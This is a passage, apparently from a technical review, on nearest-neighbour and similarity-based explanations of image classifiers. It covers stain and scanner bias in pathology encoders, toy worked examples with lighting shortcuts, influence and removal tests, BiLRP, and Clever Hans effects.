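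Further training of the encoder may work better. Filiot and colleagues at the company Waiv used it to raise the average PathoROB index of ten encoders from 0.72 to 0.87. The index also improved for hospitals that were absent from the extra training, and average performance on other pathology tasks rose. But Phikon's index on the lymph node tiles rose only from 0.01 to 0.24, so the method doesn't make every encoder robust. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes a related method that trains encoders on matching tiles of the same tissue with different stains and scanners.

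### Separating colour from scanner, preparation and patients

The robustness index uses the hospital as a label, so it combines the effects of everything that differs between hospitals. The review *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* lists differences in tissue preservation, slice thickness, staining, scanners and patient populations. Patient populations differed in the lung slides used by Kömen and colleagues, where 11 of the 38 slides from one source were of stage IIIB cancers, while three of the other four sources had none. A probe that identifies this source might be using signs of advanced disease as well as the stain.

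The scanner may matter more than the stain in some collections. Filiot and colleagues plotted Phikon-v2 embeddings of lymph node tiles from five Dutch hospitals. Tiles from the three hospitals with the same scanner model formed one group. The other two hospitals had different scanners, and the tiles from each formed a separate group. With only five hospitals and one encoder, this could be a coincidence.

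Studies can separate these causes by staining or scanning the same tissue in several ways. Filiot and colleagues describe two public collections of this kind, PLISM and SCORPION. Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models*, prepared new slides of soft tissue tumours. Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology models*, simulate different stains in existing images. The designs control different factors:

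| Images | What varies | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| PLISM | 13 staining conditions and 7 scanners | Tissue, in consecutive slices |
| SCORPION | 5 scanners | Tissue sample |
| Chai and colleagues, staining set | Staining at 30 hospitals, and 3 scanners | Tissue block and cutting |
| Chai and colleagues, scanner set | 3 scanners | Stained slide |
| Schoenpflug and colleagues | Simulated stain | Original image |

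The simulation isolates colour most completely, but it measures a model's performance, not its nearest neighbours. Comparing only images from one scanner in PLISM or the staining set nearly isolates the stain, although consecutive slices contain slightly different cells.

Filiot and colleagues used SCORPION to test directly how the scanner affects nearest neighbours. They searched for the same piece of tissue in images from other scanners, with adjacent, nearly identical pieces among the wrong candidates. They scored the search by mean average precision, which is 1 when every correct match ranks above every wrong one. H-Optimus-0 scored about 0.91 before their extra training and 0.99 after it. For this encoder, a change of scanner caused some errors but usually didn't outweigh fine details of the tissue. Another patient's tumour would be a less exact match, so a search for similar cases could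 be more sensitive to the scanner.

Chai and colleagues also trained classifiers on slides stained at one hospital to distinguish 14 tumour types. When the test slides came from many hospitals but the same type of scanner, average accuracy across tumour types fell from 93.9% to 84.2% with UNI2-h and from 82.1% to 46.6% with an ordinary ResNet-50. The type of scanner can't explain these losses, but differences in staining, preparation or patients could. The smaller loss for UNI2-h agrees with *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026), which found that pathology foundation models withstood controlled image changes better than older convolutional networks.

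### What similar cases can tell a pathologist

Suppose a pathologist in Utrecht searches for cases similar to a new tumour and gets five that share a diagnosis. If that diagnosis is common and the archive contains many examples of it from Utrecht, it is probably right for the new tumour too. Neighbour votes correctly classified 93% to 99% of tiles in the balanced lymph node set as tumour or normal tissue, depending on the pathology encoder.

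The evidence is weaker if all five cases come from Utrecht and the archive has few Utrecht cases with other plausible diagnoses, because the stain and scanner could account for much of the similarity. Five matching cases from different hospitals are stronger evidence, unless those hospitals all use Utrecht's type of scanner or see mostly that one disease. Either way, the pathologist still has to check whether the cells and tissue structure match.

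More caution is needed with difficult diagnoses, because the visible differences between them are smaller. Grisi and colleagues tested four whole-slide encoders on prostate biopsies from two hospitals. One had a positive median margin when the task was to distinguish cancer from benign tissue, but none did when the task was to distinguish six grade groups. The second test also used more biopsies and a different mix of them, so the finer distinctions may not explain the whole change.

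The pathologist also can't infer from the five nearest cases that the archive has no other relevant ones. In the lymph node collection, the first neighbour that shared only the tissue type or only the hospital typically appeared at about rank 149. If the only other example of a rare tumour came from a different hospital, it could easily be missing from the five cases displayed.

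## When a nearest-neighbour explanation misstates the model's reasons

Suppose a classifier labels a tissue image as a tumour, and the system shows the pathologist five similar tumour images, all from the same hospital. The pathologist might conclude that the classifier relied on the stain, or that it relied on the cells. The five images support neither conclusion unless the method used to choose them is related to how the classifier reached its answer. Systems differ in this respect, and in some the two are almost unrelated.

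### Four kinds of explanation by example

When a classifier takes a vote among the labels of the closest images, as the bird classifier described earlier does, the neighbours themselves drive the prediction, as *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* points out. If darkness helped to select those neighbours, it also affected the vote. When a classifier of this kind labelled the ibex as a parachute, its neighbours were pictures of parachutes against a blue sky, which showed the real cause of the mistake.

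A nearest-neighbour vote can use the embeddings of any network that produces them. *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* (2025) applies a nearest-neighbour classifier to a network's embeddings and reports no loss of accuracy compared with the original network. The neighbours exactly explain the classifier's prediction but not necessarily the original network's, because that network may reach the same answer in another way.

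In a post hoc search, a separate classifier first classifies the image, and the system then looks up the images whose embeddings are closest to that image's embedding. Deleting the collection of images being searched would not change the classifier's answer.

An influence ranking lists the training images that had the largest estimated effect on an output. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definition of a training image's influence, which is how much the loss on the new image would rise if the network had trained without that training image. Retraining once for every image takes too long, so most methods estimate influence from gradients, which describe how small changes to the network's weights would change the loss.

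A prototype network compares parts of the new image with stored training patches or vectors, and calculates its class scores from the similarities.

| Kind | How the method chooses the examples | Do they take part in computing the output? |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour vote | Closest embeddings | Yes, their labels decide it |
| Post hoc neighbours | Closest embeddings | No |
| Influence ranking | Estimated effect of training without them | Only during training |
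| Prototypes | Training selects them | Yes, similarity to them produces the scores |

Post hoc neighbours often come from the training set, so they may have helped shape the classifier's weights, but the search doesn't measure how much.

### The argument for post hoc neighbours

The case for treating post hoc neighbours as an explanation rests on three premises:

1. These images are close to the new image in the embedding.
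2. Closeness in the embedding reflects the features that the classifier used.
3. The user can see which features the images share.

Therefore the user learns why the classifier gave its answer.

Researchers often assert part of this argument without testing it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) retrieves the closest training images of the predicted class and claims that they show what the model "thinks" the input looks like. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), under the heading "Similarity not causation", claims only that the model represents the retrieved training documents and its output similarly. It argues that this holds by construction if the encoder used for the search also feeds the prediction. The documents are then close to the output, but the features that make them close may not be the ones that produced it.

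The neighbours may not even be close to the query in the classifier's own embedding. If the system searches with CLIP to explain a ResNet classifier, the neighbours are close in an embedding that the classifier never computed. A search also always returns k images, however far away they are. Ulrich and Fong, in *Interactive Visual Feature Search*, describe a tool that finds image regions with features similar to those of a region the user highlights. The tool found other mosques when given a photograph of a mosque, but when given a sketch of one, it found images with similar textures and much lower similarity scores. A user who sees the images without the scores can't tell that the match is poor.

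The user may also fail to see what the images share. Five photographs of a stadium at night have darkness, floodlights and a roofline in common, and perhaps an invisible compression pattern. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) notes that even in a neighbour vote, where the distances are easy to understand, it isn't simple to tell which features mattered most. Even so, *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) found in two experiments with 349 people that such examples made a classifier's mistakes seem more correct.

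### One display from two different classifiers

The premise that closeness reflects the features the classifier used can fail even if the search uses the classifier's own encoder. Take the two-number embedding again, where the first number is 0 for the stadium and 0.6 for the town hall, and the second is 0 for dark photographs and 0.9 for bright ones. A final layer turns these numbers into a score, and a positive score means "town hall" while a negative one means "stadium". Consider two possible final layers:

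- Content layer: score = first number − 0.3
- Brightness layer: score = 0.5 × first number + second number − 0.6

The content layer gives brightness zero weight, while the brightness layer gives it twice the weight of the building. With a dark photograph of the stadium as the query, the squared distances and scores are:

| Photograph | Squared distance from query | Content layer | Brightness layer |
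|---|---|---|---|
| Dark stadium (query) | 0 | −0.3, stadium | −0.6, stadium |
| Dark town hall | 0.36 | +0.3, town hall | −0.3, stadium |
| Bright stadium | 0.81 | −0.3, stadium | +0.3, town hall |
| Bright town hall | 1.17 | +0.3, town hall | +0.6, town hall |

Both classifiers label the query "stadium". Suppose the collection contains many other photographs of the stadium at night, and the display shows the five nearest photographs of the predicted class. All five will be dark, because a bright photograph of the stadium is 0.81 away. Both classifiers use the same encoder and collection, so the display is identical for both.

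With the content layer, darkness helped to select the five pictures but had no effect on the answer, so a user who concludes that the classifier relies on darkness is wrong. With the brightness layer, that conclusion is right, because the classifier would label the stadium "town hall" at noon. The dark neighbours then accurately show that the classifier uses brightness as a shortcut. Another user might conclude from the five stadiums that the classifier recognises the building, which is true only with the content layer.

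The display could easily also show the nearest photograph from another class, with the classifier's label for it, which would let the user tell these two classifiers apart. The user would see a dark town hall that the classifier using the content layer labels correctly and the one using the brightness layer labels a stadium. This works only if the collection has such a photograph.

Neighbours can also hide a feature that the classifier uses. Suppose a third number in the embedding is 0 for one camera and 0.1 for another, and the final layer gives it a weight of 10. Changing the camera then moves the score by 1, which is enough to change either classifier's answer from "stadium" to "town hall". But it adds only 0.01 to the squared distance, so the neighbours will come from both cameras, and the user will see no sign that the camera matters.

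Two image embeddings can differ in ways that affect the distance between them but not the classifier's output. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, for example, converts an embedding of 2,048 numbers into scores for 1,000 categories. Its output probabilities depend only on the differences between those scores, which respond to at most 999 independent directions in the embedding. Changes along the other independent directions, of which there are at least 1,049, affect the Euclidean distance but not the output. Their influence on which images are nearest neighbours depends on how much the images vary along those directions.

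Ulrich and Fong searched photographs from wildlife cameras using the features of a species classifier. When they highlighted an animal, the search found very similar regions in photographs from other locations. When they highlighted a patch of background, only photographs from the same location had a similarity above 0.7. The background features therefore carried information about the location, but a nearest-neighbour search can't show whether the classifier used that information to name the species.

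### Searching by what each feature contributed

Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, defend post hoc neighbours but change the search to compare features' contributions to the prediction. In the simplest case, a feature's contribution is its value in the embedding multiplied by the weight that connects it to the predicted class. If several layers follow the embedding, they estimate the contributions with DeepLIFT, which traces an output back through the network.

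This fixes the stadium example. With the content layer, brightness always contributes 0, so bright and dark photographs of the stadium are at distance 0 from each other, and the town halls are 0.36 away. With the brightness layer, the building contributes up to 0.3 and brightness up to 0.9, so the dark town hall is 0.09 from the query and the bright stadium is 0.81 from it. The content layer's display would show both day and night pictures of the stadium, while the brightness layer's would show only dark pictures.

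Kenny and Keane tested the method by measuring agreement, the fraction of test images for which the nearest neighbour's label matched the network's answer:

| Images and network | Plain embedding | Contributions |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 99.6% | 99.99% |
| Fashion-MNIST, clothing | 95.2% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs, 128 features | 81.1% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 features | 78.3% | 99.99% |
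| CIFAR-10, features from a large ImageNet network | 70.5% | 98.4% |

In the last row, the nearest neighbour by plain distance had a different label from the network's prediction for three images in ten, so closeness in the embedding was a poor guide to how that classifier decided. The researchers had removed the training images that the network misclassified. Leaving them in lowered agreement but didn't noticeably change which method did best.

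*Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) argues that because the contribution search mimics the network so well, it has probably captured the network's decision process. However, some of the agreement may arise because the method calculates each image's contributions using the weights of that image's own predicted class. For example, two almost identical images near the boundary between two classes might both have embeddings of about (1, 1). If the class weights are (2, 0) and (0, 2) and the network gives the images different labels, their contributions are about (2, 0) and (0, 2), at a squared distance of about 8. The method has pushed the images apart only because their labels differ. High agreement therefore shows that the neighbours reproduce the network's answer, but not that they share the features behind it.

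Another defence gives up the claim about the model's reasons. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI*, distinguish transparency, which means explaining how a system reached its answer, from justification, which means giving grounds to think the answer is good. Kenny and Keane say their method is much closer to justification. A doctor can compare a new image with confirmed cases whatever the classifier did, so a justification doesn't need the premise about the classifier's features, but it does need neighbours that resemble the query in the content that matters. If they were selected because they are dark too, they are weak evidence that the building is a stadium.

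One of Kenny and Keane's examples shows how easily justifying a prediction can be confused with identifying its cause. A network labelled a handwritten 6 as a 0. The three nearest neighbours were training images labelled 0 that looked like sixes, and Kenny and Keane say these make the error reasonable. The images do show the user a plausible source of confusion, but establishing that they caused the error would require removing them and any similar images, then retraining the network.

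### Changing the lighting and checking two things

An experiment can tell the content layer from the brightness layer even though their displays are identical:

1. Record the classifier's scores for an image, and its nearest neighbours.
2. Photograph the same subject from the same position in different light.
3. Check whether the scores change.
4. Separately, check whether the neighbours change.
5. Repeat the comparison with a second photograph in the original light, because scores and neighbours vary a little between any two photographs.

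The possible results are:

| Scores | Neighbours | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Change | Lighting affects both, so neighbours with the same lighting point to something the classifier uses |
| Stay the same | Change | Lighting selects the neighbours but isn't a reason for the answer |
| Change | Stay the same | The classifier uses lighting, and the neighbours don't reveal it |
| Stay the same | Stay the same | This change of lighting matters to neither |

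In the stadium example, brightening the photograph changes the neighbours from night pictures to day pictures for both classifiers, so only checking the scores distinguishes them. The content layer's score stays at −0.3, while the brightness layer's score rises from −0.6 to +0.3 and its answer changes to "town hall".

Researchers can also remove the lighting component from the embeddings. In the example, they would replace every image's brightness number with 0.45, the average of a balanced collection. The content layer's score again stays the same, but the brightness layer's score rises to −0.15. The answer is still "stadium", so checking only the label would not reveal the effect.

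Real encoders don't represent lighting as a single number, but researchers can estimate a lighting direction by photographing many subjects under two lights and averaging the differences between the embeddings. Removing this direction may eliminate only a small part of lighting's effect, because a single average direction can't describe shifts that depend on the object, as most did in Aubry and Russell's lighting experiment.

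Editing the photograph with software can produce an image unlike the network's training data, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that networks behave unpredictably on such images. The output may then change for reasons unrelated to the property the researcher meant to change, so taking a new photograph under a real lamp is safer.

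Researchers have run similar checks on properties other than lighting. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) deliberately created a shortcut by using a small patch to mark the "dog" class in CIFAR-10. It tested whether the patch made the network mistake ships for dogs. Because the researchers knew the shortcut in advance, they could separately check whether an influence method correctly traced the effect to the patch in the training images. The method attributed more influence to the patch as it became more common in training.

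Ulrich and Fong examined a classifier that mistook vehicles on snow for snowmobiles or snowploughs. Other researchers had reduced these mistakes by editing the network to treat snow like asphalt. Before the edit, the neighbours of a car on a snowy road included snowmobiles and snowploughs. Afterwards, they showed cars and asphalt. The neighbours and the classifier's answers both followed the ground surface, so the neighbours gave a useful clue. This evidence consists of a few examples, and Ulrich and Fong advise pairing their tool with quantitative analysis.

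A suggestive match remains a hypothesis until it is tested. In *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023) describe an image of a zebra that a network labelled "fence". Their method matched parts of the image to blue backgrounds and grassy fields in training images of fences, and they conclude that the network had learned a spurious link between these backgrounds and fences. Replacing the background behind the zebra would test this directly.

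They did test their highlighted regions in general, by hiding them in the training images and training the networks further. On bird photographs, accuracy was 45.9% after hiding the highlighted regions and 61.6% after hiding random ones. On ImageNet, the figures were 65.7% and 68.4%. The highlighted regions therefore mattered a good deal more than random ones for the birds, but only slightly more for ImageNet, where the zebra came from.

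### When lighting and class go together

Removing the lighting component can give a false result if lighting is correlated with class. In the earlier collection, nine in ten stadium photographs are dark and nine in ten town hall photographs are bright. A researcher might estimate the lighting direction by subtracting the average dark embedding from the average bright one. The true effect of lighting is (0, 0.9), but the estimate is (0.48, 0.9), because most of the bright photographs show the town hall.

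Adding this difference to a dark photograph of the stadium is supposed to brighten it, but it also moves the first number most of the way towards the town hall. The content layer's score becomes 0.48 − 0.3 = 0.18, and its prediction changes from "stadium" to "town hall". The researcher would conclude that the classifier relies on lighting, although it gives brightness zero weight. Removing the estimated direction from all the embeddings would cause a related error by also removing 22% of the squared distance between the two buildings.

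Comparing bright and dark photographs of the same building isolates the effect of lighting, but the collection must contain exceptions to the usual pattern, such as stadiums photographed by day. If it has none, the researcher needs new photographs. A stadium at noon would then be unlike anything in the classifier's training data, so the classifier's response to it may not show how it handles a slightly brighter evening picture.

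### Three minimal tests for similarity-based explanations

Hanawa and colleagues looked for a way to reject bad methods of choosing examples without having to know the model's true reasons. They proposed three tests that any acceptable method should pass:

- *Model randomisation.* Rank all the training images by their similarity to a test image, first with the trained network and then with random weights. The two rankings should have a correlation close to zero. If they match, the ranking doesn't depend on what the network learned.
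- *Identical class.* The top-ranked image should belong to the class that the network predicted.
- *Identical subclass.* Randomly merge the original classes into two large ones and train a network to tell only those apart. The top-ranked image should still come from the same original class as the test image. If cats and frogs are both in the merged class, for example, a cat should be matched with a cat.

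The randomisation test concerns faithfulness. The other two concern plausibility, meaning whether the examples would convince a user. Hanawa and colleagues ran the tests on two image collections, two text collections and two tables of data. They repeated each test ten times with 500 test examples. Some of the average results were:

| Ranking method | Randomisation | Identical class | Identical subclass |
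|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, raw input | Failed | 61.5% | 64.4% |
| Euclidean distance, last hidden layer | Passed | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Cosine similarity, last hidden layer | Passed | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| Cosine similarity, all hidden layers | Failed | 87.1% | 73.8% |
| Influence function | Passed | 37.2% | 30.9% |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | Passed | 99.6% | 75.3% |

Influence functions did badly because a few training examples with very large gradients ranked highest for many queries. Hanawa and colleagues recommend cosine similarity between gradients, which avoids this problem by ignoring their size. A low score on the class tests doesn't show that influence functions are unfaithful, though, because an image from another class can affect an output even if it makes an unconvincing example.

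None of the three tests would reliably catch neighbours that follow lighting. The randomisation test might catch them if the untrained encoder also sorted images by brightness, since the two rankings would then be correlated. But an encoder that became sensitive to lighting during training would pass. The test also can't separate the content layer from the brightness layer, because a ranking by embedding distance is the same for both. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says that randomisation tests are necessary but not sufficient for explanations that assign importance to input features, and the same applies here.

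The identical-class test detects the influence of lighting only when lighting brings an image of the wrong class to the top, as with the dark town hall. Five dark photographs of the stadium pass the test, even if lighting determined their selection. They would also pass the subclass test if the classifier's task were to separate buildings from landscapes. Researchers could make both tests sensitive to lighting by running them in the unfavourable half of a crossed test, where only the wrong classes share the query's lighting. This would show whether lighting determines the neighbours, but researchers would still need to check the classifier's scores to see whether lighting determines its answer.

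The recommended gradient method has the same blind spot, at least in a simple case. For a linear classifier, Hanawa and colleagues show that its score equals

cosine similarity of the prediction errors × cosine similarity of the features

The prediction error is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. With two classes, the similarity of the errors is 1 for images with the same label and −1 for images with different labels. Suppose the features are (1, 0, 3) for a bright cup, (1, 0, 0) for a dark cup and (0, 1, 3) for a bright shoe, and the classifier gives the third number, brightness, zero weight. With a bright cup as the query, the scores are:

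- Another bright cup: 1 × 1 = 1
- Dark cup: 1 × 0.32 = 0.32
- Bright shoe: −1 × 0.9 = −0.9

The method passes the identical-class test because it always ranks cups above shoes, but it ranks the cups themselves by brightness, which the classifier ignores. The formula may not fully describe deep networks, because they have gradients in many layers.

### Removing the examples and training again

Newer evaluations often test whether the chosen examples affected the model. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) describes a test that removes the top-ranked training images, retrains the network and checks whether its answer becomes wrong. Another test, the linear datamodeling score described in *dattri* (2024), checks whether the sum of the examples' scores predicts the model's output well after training on different subsets of the data.

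A method could do well on removal tests simply by picking images of the query's class. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) therefore allows only candidates from that class. The same idea could be applied to lighting by comparing images that match the query's lighting with images of the same class that don't.

Studies of diffusion models, which generate images, have found that visual similarity is a weak guide to which training images influenced an output. In *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), all the methods ranked skateboarding scenes highest for a generated picture of skateboarding, including general-purpose encoders that had no access to the generator. But these encoders did relatively poorly when the researchers measured the effect of removing the top-ranked images. *GUDA* (2026) likewise found that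 CLIP similarity was competitive on some ranking measures but usually worse at identifying the most influential group of training images.

Removal tests can also mislead in the other direction. In a small experiment with 500 training examples, *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* found that even rankings from an untrained network beat random selection. These rankings identified images that mattered even though they couldn't reflect anything the network had learned.

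A failed removal test also does not prove that the neighbours share nothing with the model's reasons. If the brightness layer had learned from thousands of dark stadium photographs, removing the five shown as neighbours would barely change it, and it would still use darkness.

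## Finding out which property two similar images share

A nearest neighbour shows that two images have similar embeddings, but the viewer has to guess which property they share. Two night photographs of a stadium might match because of the roofline, the floodlights or the darkness. The argument for using neighbours as post hoc explanations assumes that users can see which features the images share. Researchers have tried to help by marking the regions that make two images similar, and by changing one property at a time to see how much the similarity falls.

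### Dividing similarity among pairs of regions

*Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) introduced BiLRP, a method that divides the similarity of two images among pairs of regions, one from each image. It explains the dot product of the two embeddings, which is their cosine similarity before dividing by the vectors' lengths.

BiLRP builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which explains a single number that a network computes. LRP divides that number among the values in the layer below, roughly in proportion to how much each contributed, and repeats this layer by layer until every pixel has a share. BiLRP applies it to two images:

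1. Compute the embeddings of both images.
2. Use LRP to divide each number in each embedding among the regions of its image.
3. For every pair of regions, multiply their shares of the same embedding number, and add up these products over all the numbers.

Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for the shape of a building and one for darkness. A night photograph of a stadium has the embedding (1, 3), and a night photograph of a town hall has (0.5, 3), so their dot product is 0.5 + 9 = 9.5. Each photograph has two regions, the building and the sky. The shape number comes entirely from the building, while the building contributes 1 to the darkness number and the sky contributes 2. BiLRP then gives these results:

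| Region in stadium photograph | Region in town hall photograph | From shape | From darkness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Building | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Building | Sky | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Sky | Building | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Sky | Sky | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The totals add up to 9.5, of which darkness across both regions supplies 9. BiLRP displays only the totals, as lines of different strengths between the two images. The strongest line connects the two skies, so a user might think that the sky matters most. Displaying the two middle columns would reveal the contribution of darkness, but only because each number in this example has a known meaning, unlike those in a real embedding.

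Eberle and colleagues tested BiLRP on a network they trained to count the matches between two sequences of six digits, so a correct explanation had to link the matching digits. BiLRP came closer to the correct links than three simpler methods. This is good evidence that it can locate a match between two parts, but the task didn't test properties of a whole image, such as the overall darkness of a photograph. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) points out that BiLRP essentially replaces the network's calculations with a linear approximation, which may be inaccurate for some images.

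With photographs and the VGG-16 network, BiLRP sometimes found expected matches, such as the eyes of two birds, and sometimes surprising ones. In one pair of pictures with a large animal in each, the similarity came from a small white calf at the side of one picture. In a video of a footballer taking a corner kick, part of the similarity between nearby frames came from the motionless corner flag. From the similarity scores alone, someone might have concluded that the network could recognise the player in any pose.

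In the explanations of face comparisons, the last layer before the classifier seemed to match only a few features, such as the eyes or nose, while an intermediate layer matched more of the face. A test confirmed that the last layer was worse for identifying people. A classifier that had to identify 605 people was right 62% of the time with the intermediate layer and 19% with the last one.

### Annotations, logos and people

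*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) uses BiLRP to look for similarities that are right for the wrong reasons. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's body language. *Nature Machine Intelligence* later published the paper as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.

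In one experiment, researchers trained a classifier to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays using embeddings from PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP further trained on medical images and captions. All the positive X-rays came from a collection on GitHub, while most of the negative ones came from a much larger American collection. The classifier was 88.6% accurate on 140 test images, half of them positive. It made no mistakes on the American images, but it wrongly detected COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 negative GitHub images.

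BiLRP traced the similarity between pairs of positive X-rays to text-like annotations on both images. Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that the reliance on text made it hard to separate positive from negative images within the GitHub collection. This would explain the false alarms, although 25 images are too few for a precise error rate.

The researchers also trained classifiers on the embeddings of general-purpose encoders to distinguish eight kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish. For two pictures of garbage trucks, BiLRP traced the similarity between their CLIP embeddings to a text logo in the corner. With SimCLR and the related method Barlow Twins, the similarity came from the truck itself. For pictures of fish, the similarity in all three encoders came from the people in the photographs, not the fish.

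To find out whether this mattered, Kauffmann and colleagues inserted a logo into every truck picture, so that the logo no longer helped to identify the type. For fish, they kept only the pictures with people and rebalanced the classes. The accuracies were:

| Encoder | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on all | Fish, original | Fish, people in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
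| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Supervised | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The logo reduced accuracy noticeably only for CLIP, as expected from BiLRP. Removing the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text raised accuracy on the pictures with logos to 85.0%. These changes are stronger evidence than the BiLRP displays alone, which show only a few pairs of images. The fish result is less clear because pictures with people may be harder to classify. The supervised encoder also lost two points on them.

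Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these effects mainly to how the encoders learn. A person in the middle of a photograph appears in many of its crops, so an encoder can match the crops just by recognising the person. Text and faces often help CLIP match a picture to its caption.

### Masking regions and linking parts

BiLRP needs access to the network's layers. Distance Explainer, introduced by Meijer and Bos (2025), in *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer*, needs only the embeddings. It explains the distance between an image and a reference, which can be another image or a caption:

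1. Hide random parts of the image, compute the embedding of what remains, and measure its cosine distance from the reference.
2. Repeat this with many random masks, and rank the masks by the resulting distance.
3. Keep a fixed percentage of the masks from each end of the ranking.
4. Combine these masks into a heat map, which colours each region by its importance.

A region helped to make two items similar if hiding it tends to increase the distance between them, and made them different if hiding it tends to reduce that distance. For example, Meijer and Bos expected wings to make a bee similar to a fly, and the bee's stripes to make it different.

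Meijer and Bos first weighted each mask by its distance, but the distances typically differed by less than 0.0001, so they ranked the masks instead. Ranking ignores the size of these differences, so a heat map can look equally clear whether a region mattered a lot or hardly at all. They report that the method identified relevant features effectively, but their comparisons between images used a classifier's scores for 1,000 categories instead of an ordinary embedding. They used CLIP embeddings only to compare images with captions.

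Kenny and colleagues also use the classifier's prediction to choose which matching parts to highlight. Their main method finds the region of the new image that contributed most to the prediction. It then searches the 50 nearest neighbours for the region with the most similar features, considering only regions that were also important in those neighbours. The user sees a box around each of the two regions. For example, when a network misclassified a leopard as a cheetah, the boxes showed similar spots and body parts on the two animals.

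### What a heat map leaves open

Heat maps and boxes show where two images match but not which property they share. A highlighted wing may match another wing in colour, shape, texture or brightness, and the highlight would look the same in each case. A user who sees boxes around two wings would naturally conclude that the network compared wings, although it may have matched them because both were dark.

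A change in overall light is especially hard to show because it affects the whole image. In the BiLRP example, darkness contributed to all four pairs of regions. Masking has a similar problem because hiding part of a night sky leaves the rest of the photograph dark, so the image and the reference still share that property. The colour that fills the hidden region can also change the image's overall brightness.

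Showing several examples of the same match can help identify the shared property. In *This Looks Like Those*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) modified prototype networks to show several training patches for each prototype instead of one. They report accuracy comparable to that of the original networks. If the patches have different shapes but are all the same shade of blue, colour is the likely reason for the match. But the patches can isolate one property only if they differ in the others.

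### Dividing importance among properties

Another method divides the importance among properties instead of regions. Kauffmann and colleagues did this for level of detail, in a system that detects faulty products by measuring how much the pixels of a new photograph differ from those in photographs of good products. They rewrote each image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to very fine, and calculated how much each pattern contributed to the result.

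The explanation suggested that the system relied heavily on irrelevant fine detail, and an experiment confirmed this. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths away some of this detail, the system missed 26% of faults, up from 4%. The broadest pattern in this kind of calculation is the image's average brightness, so the same approach could give brightness its own score.

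However, a high score for brightness may not mean that the model uses brightness. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. They separated each image into hue, lightness and saturation, gave all the images a similar distribution of lightness, and then made some darker and others lighter. They trained networks to tell animals from vehicles on three versions of the collection:

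- *Confounded:* half of the animal pictures were darker and half of the vehicle pictures were lighter, so lightness helped to predict the class.
- *Balanced:* a quarter of the pictures in each class were darker and a quarter were lighter.
- *Baseline:* none of the pictures were darker or lighter.

The networks trained on confounded images used lightness. Clark and colleagues measured how often a network ranked a random image of one class above a random image of the other, where 50% is chance. These networks scored 96.8% on new confounded images but only 64.3% on balanced ones. The networks trained on balanced images scored about 89% on both.

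If importance scores reflected what a network had learned, lightness should have received a larger share in the networks trained on confounded images. Four of the five methods tested, including two versions of LRP, instead gave lightness more importance in lighter images and less in darker ones, regardless of how the network had been trained. The fifth, an older method called Deconvolution, gave lightness more importance in both the darker and the lighter images, but only for networks trained on confounded images. This is roughly what a good method should do, although it is a single result on one task.

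A simple classifier shows how such scores can mislead. Suppose its output is 0.5 minus the image's lightness, with a positive output meaning "animal" and a negative one "vehicle". An image with a lightness of 0.1 gives 0.4, or "animal", and one with a lightness of 0.9 gives −0.4, or "vehicle". Lightness determines both answers. But a method that multiplies each input by its weight gives lightness a contribution of −0.9 in the light image and only −0.1 in the dark one, so the darkness that made the dark image an "animal" appears to matter very little.

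Clark and colleagues found a similar pattern with a translucent watermark on pictures of cats and dogs. Some networks learned from pictures in which the watermark was much more common on dogs, some from pictures in which it was equally common on both, and some from pictures without it. In all three groups, the watermark's area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it wasn't. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in these scores, depending on the method, while whether it had been informative or merely common during training explained only 2% to 3%.

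They then reversed how the computer stored brightness, so that dark pixels had large values. The pictures looked the same, but for two of the methods the watermark now lowered the area's importance. At least for those methods, the scores depended strongly on the size of the stored numbers.

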